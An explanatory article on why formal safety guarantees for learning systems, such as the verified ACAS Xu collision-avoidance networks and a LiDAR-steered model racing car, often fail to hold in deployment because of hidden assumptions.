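# Why safety proofs for learning systems rarely hold in deployment

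## What a safety proof says and what it takes for granted

A safety guarantee is a theorem that a system has a stated safety property whenever a list of assumptions holds. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proved such theorems about systems that learn from data or by trial and error, including controllers for aircraft and cars, image classifiers, and robots that explore a room. An engineer can apply such a theorem to a particular machine only if its assumptions hold for that machine, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the proof.

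### A true theorem and an overflowing tank

Suppose a pump adds at most 2 litres a second to a 100-litre tank. A controller reads the level every 5 seconds and shuts the pump off permanently if the level is 90 litres or more. The claim is that the tank cannot overflow.

The proof is short. The pump can add at most 2 × 5 = 10 litres between checks, so if the level is below 90 litres at one check, it is below 100 at the next. If the level is 90 or more at a check, the pump stops and the level rises no further. So a tank that starts below 90 litres always stays below 100.

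A pump that delivers 2.5 litres a second would add 12.5 litres between checks, so a level just under 90 litres at one check could reach nearly 102.5 by the next, overflowing the 100-litre tank. The proof is still correct, but it covers only pumps that add at most 2 litres a second, so rereading it would not reveal the problem.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general pattern as an implication. Their "abstract guarantee" is a property of a model, together with the data and components that went into the design. Their "operational guarantee" is a property of the real system in its real surroundings. Only the assumption connects them:

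abstract guarantee + assumption ⇒ operational guarantee

No observation can refute the abstract part. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, illustrate this with row-hammer attacks, in which a program flips bits in memory cells it never writes to by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Such an attack can defeat software with a flawless security proof, but the proof remains valid because it concerns a model in which a memory cell changes only when something writes to it.

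The philosopher James Fetzer drew a harsher conclusion in *Program verification* in 1988. He argued that algorithms can be proved correct because they are logical structures, but programs cannot because they are causal, so verification cannot guarantee how a program performs, even in theory. He is right that a proof cannot guarantee this by itself, but it is still useful because, as Murray and van Oorschot argue, it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. The owner of the tank can check the pump, the clock, the gauge and the starting level instead of thinking through every possible sequence of fillings.

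### Seven kinds of assumption

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checking, and sorted them into fourteen kinds. Seven broader kinds cover most of what goes wrong with learning systems.

A safety proof assumes that its specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe, matches what people want. A pump that never runs also satisfies the specification "The level never exceeds 100 litres". In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that should split a number C into two factors, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, and the proof of its correctness is valid. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have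 stated, not necessarily what you mean".

The environment model is the proof's mathematical description of the world. In the tank's model, water comes only from the pump, so the proof no longer applies if rain falls in through an open lid. Smith gives the example of the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which indicated a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because it would have compared the program with a specification, and both would have been based on a model that left out the moon.

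Even a model of the right shape contains numerical constants that someone has to supply. The 2.5-litre pump makes one of these constants wrong and leaves the rest of the model correct. Many proofs about learning systems need a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast one quantity can change as another changes; the tank's 2 litres a second is one. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) ranks this among the weaker assumptions in the field and still calls it challenging to verify in practice. Verification is hard because measurements give the steepest change seen so far, which may not be the steepest possible.

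The proof also depends on accurate and timely sensing. If the gauge reads 4 litres low, the true level can reach almost 104. If one reading goes missing, the pump runs for ten seconds between checks and the level can reach almost 110. Authors can state such conditions explicitly, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that applies only if at most k of every m successive measurements are lost, but few others do this. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5 per cent of the labels in Li and colleagues' survey, against 53.8 per cent for assumptions about the model, and they infer that many authors take accurate sensors for granted.

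Proofs usually assume that arithmetic is exact and that the running program faithfully implements the algorithm. But computers round numbers, and their clocks drift. If what the controller counts as 5 seconds lasts 6, the tank can reach almost 102 litres. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must still take on trust, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself. Such a list describes the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply but that the proof does not cover. The trusted base is never empty because, as seL4's developers note, some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to validate them by other means.

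If someone may be trying to cause the failure, the proof also needs a threat model, which is the set of actions the attacker can take. The tank's proof assumes that no one props the valve open. For image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, the usual threat model allows small changes to the pixels. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that rotating or shifting the picture is likely to fall outside that threat model.

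Finally, a safety proof has an operating range, the conditions under which its guarantee applies. If the pump is switched on with 97 litres already in the tank and the first check comes 5 seconds later, the level can reach 107 litres. Li and colleagues found that many published guarantees of safety and robustness likewise hold only from certain starting states, and they worry that later users will take these guarantees to be general.

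These kinds overlap. One engineer may say that the model of the 2.5-litre pump had the wrong constant, another that the owner ran the controller outside its range. Classifying an assumption matters less than writing it down in a form that others can test, which Li and colleagues say rarely happens. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme for controlling AI agents that also makes a specific party responsible for each assumption.

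### Neural networks and the programs that verify them

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants and passes the results through a nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A training program gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The finished network may steer a car or label a photograph, but it contains no rule that a person could read and check.

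Developers have mostly checked networks by running them on a large collection of inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that this falls short because the possible inputs are effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample can still go wrong elsewhere. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property over a whole set of inputs at once. The property has the form "for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y", and the verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

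A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property, and complete if it returns "holds" for every true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed, so they sometimes fail to prove properties that are true. Suppose a toy network takes an input x between 0 and 1. One unit computes a = ReLU(x), another computes b = ReLU(x + 1), and the output is b − a, which is always 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit gets 0 to 1 for a and 1 to 2 for b, so it can conclude only that b − a lies between 0 and 2. It therefore cannot prove that the output always exceeds 0.5 and has to return "unknown", although the property is true. Complete methods avoid this failure, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the running time of every known complete method can grow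 exponentially with the size of the network.

Soundness itself assumes that the deployed network computes exactly the function the verifier analyzed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers treat the network as an exact mathematical function, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. A property that a verifier correctly proves for the function can therefore fail in the deployed network.

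### Why three fields turned to proof

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect more total reward. The procedure takes no account of harm unless someone designs it to. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast and so becomes more likely to collide with others.

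Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm during training, after it, or both. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formulation, which is to choose the policy π that maximizes the expected total reward J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ b. Here C(π) is the expected total of some cost, such as collisions, and b is the most that the designer will tolerate. This constraint limits an average, but Zhao and colleagues argue that many real constraints have to hold at every step, because a low average doesn't undo a single failure, such as a robot dropping and breaking a glass.

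Proof is attractive here because a robot that learns by making errors makes them in the world, so testing it is itself dangerous. But Zhao and colleagues found that every theoretical guarantee in their survey depended on assumptions or prior knowledge. Researchers who know a machine's equations of motion can get firm guarantees, but only for a few kinds of machine. Those who start from recorded data get weaker guarantees, which hold only with some probability. The methods with the fewest assumptions are the easiest to apply to new machines, but they don't guarantee safety at every step.

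Researchers developed certified robustness because attackers kept breaking defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter a classifier's answer. Cullen and colleagues describe how training against one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, which were countered by a defence called defensive distillation until attackers defeated that too. A certificate was meant to end this cycle by proving that no change to an input within a stated size alters the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. In symbols, if the distance between x and x′ is at most r, then F(x) = F(x′). The answer need not be correct, and Cullen and colleagues note that a classifier that puts every picture in the same category would earn a certificate for all of them.

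Research on verified controllers began with neural networks that steer physical machines, where a wrong output can do damage and a large sample of correct outputs gives little reassurance. The methods came from older work on reachability (which states a system can get to), optimisation and search. Much of the research concerns open-loop properties, which are properties of a single output of the controller for given inputs. "At a reading of 90 or more, the command is off" is an open-loop property of the tank's controller. "The tank never overflows" is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the controller and its surroundings affect each other over time. With the 2.5-litre pump, the tank overflows even though the controller still gives the right command at every reading.

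### Broken in use, or never used

A guarantee can fail in deployment because one of its assumptions turns out to be false, as happened with the 2.5-litre pump. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main ethical risk of the theory as practitioners in fields such as healthcare invoking a bound where its assumptions do not hold. It recommends explicit checklists of assumptions as one remedy.

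The system may also go unused because nobody can meet the assumptions or find out whether they hold. The theorem about the tank is no use to an owner who has an old pump and no data sheet, even though nothing has overflowed.

It seems common for reinforcement learning methods never to be deployed. In 2022, Gu and colleagues judged that most applications were only simulations. In November 2026, *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues) still reported that learned policies often beat conventional controllers in simulation but rarely reach production in safety-critical processes. Assumptions are part of the reason, since the firmest guarantees require explicit equations that, according to Zhao and colleagues, are rarely available outside controlled settings. A proof can also restrict its users so tightly that they choose something else. One of seL4's security theorems applies only if the kernel's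 mechanism for delivering device interrupts is off, so drivers must poll each device instead. Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many.

Assumptions are not the only possible reason. A plant manager with a stable conventional controller may see no need for a learned one, even one with a safety proof. Jang and colleagues blame the lack of a principled way to decide whether a policy is safe to deploy, and they offer a procedure that limits the chance of approving an unsafe one. They tested it on two simulated industrial processes. Its guarantee also depends on conditions, which they list along with what would violate each. One condition is that the policy under review must be statistically interchangeable with those used to calibrate the procedure. Selection bias violates this condition, so an operator who trains fifty policies and submits the best-looking one may already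 have broken it.

These cases leave different evidence. When a system fails in use, someone can trace the failure to an assumption, measure the pump and correct the assumed value. A system that never left the laboratory has no accidents on record, but that isn't evidence that its assumptions were true.

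## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that tracks another aircraft nearby and advises which way to turn. In the mid-2010s researchers compressed an early prototype into small neural networks, and these networks became one of the most popular test cases for verifiers. In 2017 a verifier proved several properties of the networks. In 2022 two other researchers showed that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a collision, even though the earlier proofs were correct.

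### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

Engineers design ACAS X systems by scoring each possible advisory in advance for a great many encounters and storing the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the encounter and gives the advisory with the best score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the ACAS Xu table for horizontal turns. Its seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until the vertical gap between them closes, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

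The table covered 120 million combinations of inputs and took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. That was too large for the certified computers on existing aircraft, where Julian and colleagues thought a version under 120 megabytes would fit. Modern hardware could hold the full table, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Simpler forms of compression were too inaccurate. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of cases.

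A neural network did better after one change to its training. The best and second-best scores are often close, so a network can approximate every score well and still rank the wrong advisory first. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72 to 74 per cent with the ordinary penalty to 90 to 94 per cent.

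The version that verifiers later examined has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the vertical gap closes. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. When Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters, the compressed system beat the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. They attributed this to the network's smoother scores, since the table's scores jump from one grid point to the next.

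### How a verifier splits the cases

Simulations test only a sample of encounters, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and tried it on the 45 networks (*Reluplex*, 2017). To check a property, the verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning a set of values that satisfies the network's equations, lies within the range of inputs and violates the property. If no counterexample exists, the property holds over that range.

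The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, can handle the weighted sums in a network. The ReLU units are harder because each follows one rule when its input is positive (active) and another when its input is negative (inactive). The simplex method can work with either rule but not with a choice between them, so the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one for each rule.

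Take the toy network from the previous section, which computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 1) and outputs b − a. Let x now run from −1 to 1, and suppose the property is that the output stays below 1.5. Tracking ranges alone gives 0 to 1 for a and 0 to 2 for b, which would allow an output as high as 2. A verifier that splits cases can do better:

1. It looks for an x that makes b − a at least 1.5.
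2. The input to the second unit, x + 1, is never negative. So b = x + 1 throughout, and this unit needs no split.
3. The input to the first unit, x, can have either sign, so the verifier splits the problem here.
4. In the inactive case, x ≤ 0 and a = 0. The output is x + 1, which is at most 1, so this case contains no counterexample.
5. In the active case, x ≥ 0 and a = x. The output is (x + 1) − x = 1, so this case contains none either.

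The property therefore holds for every x in the range. If one of the cases had contained a solution, the verifier would have returned it as a counterexample.

Splitting each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network into its two cases would produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check. Reluplex therefore delays splitting. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often fixed every other unit in one of its two cases.

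One of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ s_clear > min(s_turn)

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and v_own and v_int are the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. The network gives each advisory a score s, and the advisory with the lowest score is the best. The right-hand side therefore means that at least one of the four turns has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

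Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours altogether. Five more of the ten properties also held wherever Katz and colleagues tested them. Another held for 41 networks, but the verifier ran out of time on the remaining four, and it ran out of time on one property altogether. The last two properties failed. Katz and colleagues report one of these failures as acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The other exposed a disagreement with the original table, which called for retraining. (Reluplex rounds its own arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't guarantee that the program is sound, only the method.)

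### Why the right advisory may not prevent a collision

The property about the intruder straight ahead is an open-loop property, and it implies little about safety. At the stated speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. The usual measure of failure in this field is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. If the two aircraft are at the same height, a near mid-air collision is by then unavoidable whatever the network advises, even if the network satisfies the property.

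Even if each advisory earlier in an encounter satisfies the property proved for it, the sequence of advisories may be unsafe. The system chooses a new advisory every second, and its previous advisory determines which network it uses next. A left turn may be reasonable at one moment and a right turn reasonable a few seconds later, but the two can cancel out. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the whole encounter, which requires an environment model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on the table to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

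### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property that no encounter ends in a near mid-air collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Real conditions would be much harder, but a collision under these assumptions can't be blamed on a noisy sensor or a slow pilot.

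The program worked backwards from collisions. It divided all the possible collision states into about 1.27 million small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical gap had been closing. For each set, it calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those earlier states, and kept only the states in which the networks gave the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this second by second. If no states remained, that collision was impossible. If the remaining states reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles), where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter could end in that collision.

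Position and speed vary continuously, so the program could not run the networks on every possible state. Bak and Tran therefore rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, starting with steps of 100 feet per second for speed. The rounding left a finite number of inputs, so the program could run the network on each one without splitting ReLU units. Because rounding also changes the system, they replayed each counterexample on the original networks, and if no collision occurred there, they searched again on a finer grid.

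The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the slow aircraft could not get clear in time. Bak and Tran thought a longer range might fix this. They were more concerned about a tail chase in which the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third case, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the networks receive them as very different numbers, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision.

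Because many of the counterexamples involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's own speed. They obtained a proof for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs and only to speeds above about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid led to a collision at 964 feet per second in the system using the original networks.

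Random testing found some of these problems but missed others. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. With both aircraft in level flight, each batch contained about 17 unsafe paths on average. When the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches found none. The simulations also missed whole types of failure. In level flight, they never produced a collision in which the network-controlled aircraft was flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

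These results don't show that an aircraft would be safer without the networks. Designers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces near-collisions over many realistic encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few collisions. Bak and Tran also searched only the networks, not the table, so the fault may lie in the original design as much as in the compression. They did refute the closed-loop claim that people might have read into the earlier proofs. Those proofs failed to rule out collisions because their specifications didn't cover whether the aircraft would stay apart, not because an assumption about sensors or pilots turned out to be false.

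### Faster verifiers and closed-loop tools

Verifiers of open-loop properties have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Their developers have compared them every year since 2020 in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which deducts fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. The benchmarks still include the ten ACAS Xu properties, which make up 186 problems. Reluplex took from seconds to days on each, and never finished some of them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three of the seven ranked tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. Other benchmarks use far larger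 networks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

Solving all 186 problems gives no new evidence about whether the aircraft stay apart, because the properties have not changed since 2017. Some newer benchmarks include the closed loop. One, cersyve, combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety condition into a single network. The verifier must prove that every state marked as safe satisfies the safety condition and leads to another safe state, as in the water tank proof. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these problems, for systems with two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerns a small drone whose equations of motion are themselves a trained network, so how well a proof applies in practice depends on how closely that network matches a real drone's motion.

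A separate yearly competition deals entirely with closed-loop properties. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe this year's edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a smaller system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Another is a car that must keep its distance when the car in front slows down. The proof must cover only five seconds, and the front car's starting speed varies only between 32 and 32.2. Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about networks that control physical systems a key challenge.

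Restrictions like these are common in closed-loop proofs. Before Bak and Tran, other researchers proved a simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system safe, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds, and the analysis took 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's backward search covered the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute on a 128-processor server, though their method had some advantage in this comparison because they had rounded the inputs.

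Bak and Tran propose doing that rounding on the aircraft itself. If the onboard software always rounds its inputs before it runs the network, the network behaves like a large lookup table, and a proof about the rounded system applies directly. The verifier only has to run the network, so the network's size and type hardly matter. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly. The method can handle five or six inputs but not the thousands of pixels in a camera image, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with each added input. Rounding also does not make a bad controller safe. The rounded ACAS Xu networks also allowed collisions over most of their speed range, and the designers would still have to retrain or change them.

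### What flies, and what regulators accept

The ACAS X systems still make their decisions with large lookup tables, according to *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. The paper describes networks as an option under study for small aircraft with little storage. ACAS Xu flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, before researchers published the neural network version. In April 2026, Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* reported more flight tests of the ACAS X algorithm for uncrewed aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was finalizing its certification standards for such systems.

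There seems to be no published account of the 45 networks flying on any aircraft. The conference talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports that engineers have flown a neural network for collision avoidance, with additional safeguards against unintended behaviour, but it may have been different from these 45. The 45 networks therefore belong with the proved systems that never went into service. Their collisions happened only in simulation, and there is no accident record to show how often they would have occurred in real airspace.

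Certification is a large part of why learned components rarely get further. Under the established rules for airborne software, developers show that each part of the code serves a stated requirement. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that nothing in a learned component's source code can be traced to a requirement, because the behaviour comes from the trained weights. It also concluded that neither the usual tests of code coverage nor formal methods could yet make up for this, and recommended a monitor that switches to a safe alternative. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* states that networks that replace tables must be exhaustively verified as safe before they can be certified for use on aircraft.

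Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee reviewed the existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that they were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. The committee has since been writing a new standard for developing and checking learned components, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

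That standard is late. In August 2025, slides that SAE International (2025) prepared for an FAA meeting gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Regulators have shown interest in proof as evidence, and in 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a report with Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for learned components. But until the joint standard is published, a manufacturer that wants to put a neural network in charge of collision avoidance cannot use it to find out which properties to prove or how much a proof would count.

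## A verified racing car in a real hallway

Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions covered the closed loop, but it assumed perfect sensors, and the collisions it found happened only in simulation. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) included a sensor in their proof and then tested the verified system on a real machine, a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to drive along a hallway and round a right-angled corner. A neural network steered the car using only LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to whatever each of its laser rays hits. Two of the verified controllers crashed in almost every run in an ordinary hallway.

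### A model of the car and its laser rays

A closed-loop proof needs equations for how the car moves. Ivanov and colleagues used the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. If the car is at position (x, y) with speed v, heading θ and steering angle δ, then

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45

where 0.45 is the distance in metres between the front and rear wheels. A fourth equation gives the car's speed for a given throttle. They held the throttle constant, which limited the car to about 2.4 metres per second (5 miles per hour), although it can reach 40 miles per hour. They also left out sideways slip, because most verification tools could not handle the inverse tangent in its formula. At such low speeds this made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

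The proof also needs a formula for what each ray should measure. If d is the shortest distance from the car to a wall, and φ is the angle between the ray and a line straight to that wall, then

reading = d / cos φ

When the car is 1 metre from a wall, a ray pointing straight at the wall gives a reading of 1 metre, and a ray 60 degrees away from that direction gives 2 metres. Near the corner the rays can reach four different walls, so the model first determines which wall each ray hits. A ray that hits nothing within 5 metres returns the maximum reading.

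This formula is simple to calculate but hard to use in a proof. For a ray pointing straight at a wall 1 metre away, an error of one degree in the car's heading changes the reading by less than a millimetre. For a ray 75 degrees away from that direction, the same error can change the reading by 27 centimetres. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both cases.

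### Training the network and proving it safe

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning. A network earned 10 points for every time step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. It also lost points for steering sharply on straight stretches, because they wanted smooth steering that would be easier to verify. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3, which is a later variant of DDPG designed to make training more stable. Each algorithm produced six controllers that used 21 rays.

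The controllers were verified with Verisig, a tool that Ivanov and Weimer (2018) had introduced the year before. Verisig turns a network into a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with switches between modes. This works because the units in these networks are smooth. Each unit computes tanh z, an S-shaped function of its input z. Let g(t) = tanh(tz). Then g starts at 0, changes at the rate dg/dt = z(1 − g²), and reaches tanh z at t = 1. Calculating the unit's output is therefore the same as following this equation from t = 0 to t = 1, which existing tools for hybrid systems can do.

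One such tool, Flow*, then tracks the network and the car together. It starts with a set of possible positions and repeatedly calculates a slightly enlarged set that must contain every state the car could reach next. If none of these sets comes within 0.3 metres of a wall, the car is safe in the model. The enlargements add up, so Ivanov and colleagues divided the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into strips 0.5 centimetres wide and used narrower strips where that failed. The proof covers 7 seconds, long enough for the car to turn the corner and get about halfway down the next hallway.

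Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve controllers, averaging 1 to 2.5 hours per strip. It ran out of time on four others and crashed on the last. These five controllers are unverified, but the analysis did not show that they were unsafe.

A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. With 41 rays, two of the 100 strips were unfinished after 24 hours, and with 61 rays, no proof finished. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time, so a faster verifier for the network alone would have saved at most that much. Most of the remaining time went into the model of the car and its LiDAR, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

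### Ten runs per controller

Ivanov and colleagues then tested each of the twelve controllers on a car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker condition than staying 0.3 metres from the walls.

| Training algorithm and proof | Safe runs out of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs out of 10, unmodified hallway |
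|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2 controllers) | 9, 9 | 0, 2 |
| DDPG, unverified (4 controllers) | 10, 10, 7, 9 | 8, 8, 4, 0 |
| TD3, verified (5 controllers) | 8, 10, 10, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| TD3, unverified (1 controller) | 9 | 9 |

LiDAR errors caused the crashes. A shiny surface can deflect a ray, and the sensor then registers no obstacle in that direction. The formula in the proof does not account for deflected rays, so the theorem did not apply to a hallway that produced them. Researchers call the difference between a system's modeled and real behavior the sim-to-real gap.

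The theorem rules out every crash in the first 7 seconds, so if a verified controller crashes in that time, some assumption was false in that run. The seven verified controllers crashed 6 times in 70 runs with the surfaces covered and 23 times in 70 in the unmodified hallway. Covering the surfaces did not eliminate all LiDAR faults, and the remaining faults caused the crashes in the covered hallway too.

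Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how safe each controller is. A controller with 9 safe runs out of 10 could have a long-run success rate of about 56 to more than 99 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), so the difference between 9 and 8 means little. A score of 0 out of 10 puts the rate below about 31 per cent, so the gap between the best and worst controllers is real.

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance when the surfaces were covered. Their results don't really support this, because the unverified controllers did about as well there, with 45 safe runs out of 50, compared with 64 out of 70 for the verified ones. The trials do suggest that the ray formula is fairly accurate when few rays are deflected.

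In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered much more than the proof. TD3 controllers had 54 safe runs out of 60 and DDPG controllers had 22. How hard a controller was to verify may also have indicated how safely it would drive. The five controllers verified with 0.5-centimetre strips each had 9 safe runs, while the two that needed 0.2-centimetre strips had 0 and 2. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs narrower strips may be more sensitive to small changes in its inputs. But all five of the easier controllers were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

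### Adding the missing rays to the model

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays at random around the corner. The DDPG controller that had no safe runs in the real hallway was safe in 24 per cent of these simulations, and two TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 per cent. They then tried to train a controller to cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one.

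In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded runs from the real hallway to train a network that predicts which rays a surface would deflect, given the car's position and heading and the ideal scan. Their model replaces those readings with the maximum distance. They also trained a "denoiser", a small network that turns a corrupted scan into something like a clean one. With both networks added to the loop, they used Verisig to prove that one of the TD3 controllers could round the corner safely.

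The extra realism increased the processor time for the same controller's proof from about 90 hours in 2019 to about 24,600 hours with the two new networks, though the proofs ran on different computers. It also replaced one assumption with another, that rays go missing exactly where the learned model predicts. That model predicted every ray correctly in only 87 per cent of the recorded scans, all of which it had been trained on because there was too little data to set any aside for testing. In simulations with this model, a controller that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe 29 per cent of the time. Waite and colleagues left new physical trials to future work.

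*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) splits the controller of a similar car into a network that estimates the car's position relative to its intended path and a simple rule that steers fully left or fully right. The proof then needs only a statistical bound on the error in that estimate and doesn't have to predict each ray.

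They obtained the limit by conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer records the worst error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors by size. The worst error in a hundredth run is equally likely to fall at any place in the order, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. Geng, Waite and their co-authors calculated separate limits for different parts of the track, because errors were largest near the corner. They then used these limits in Verisig to prove, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car stays about 20 centimetres from the walls for 5 seconds.

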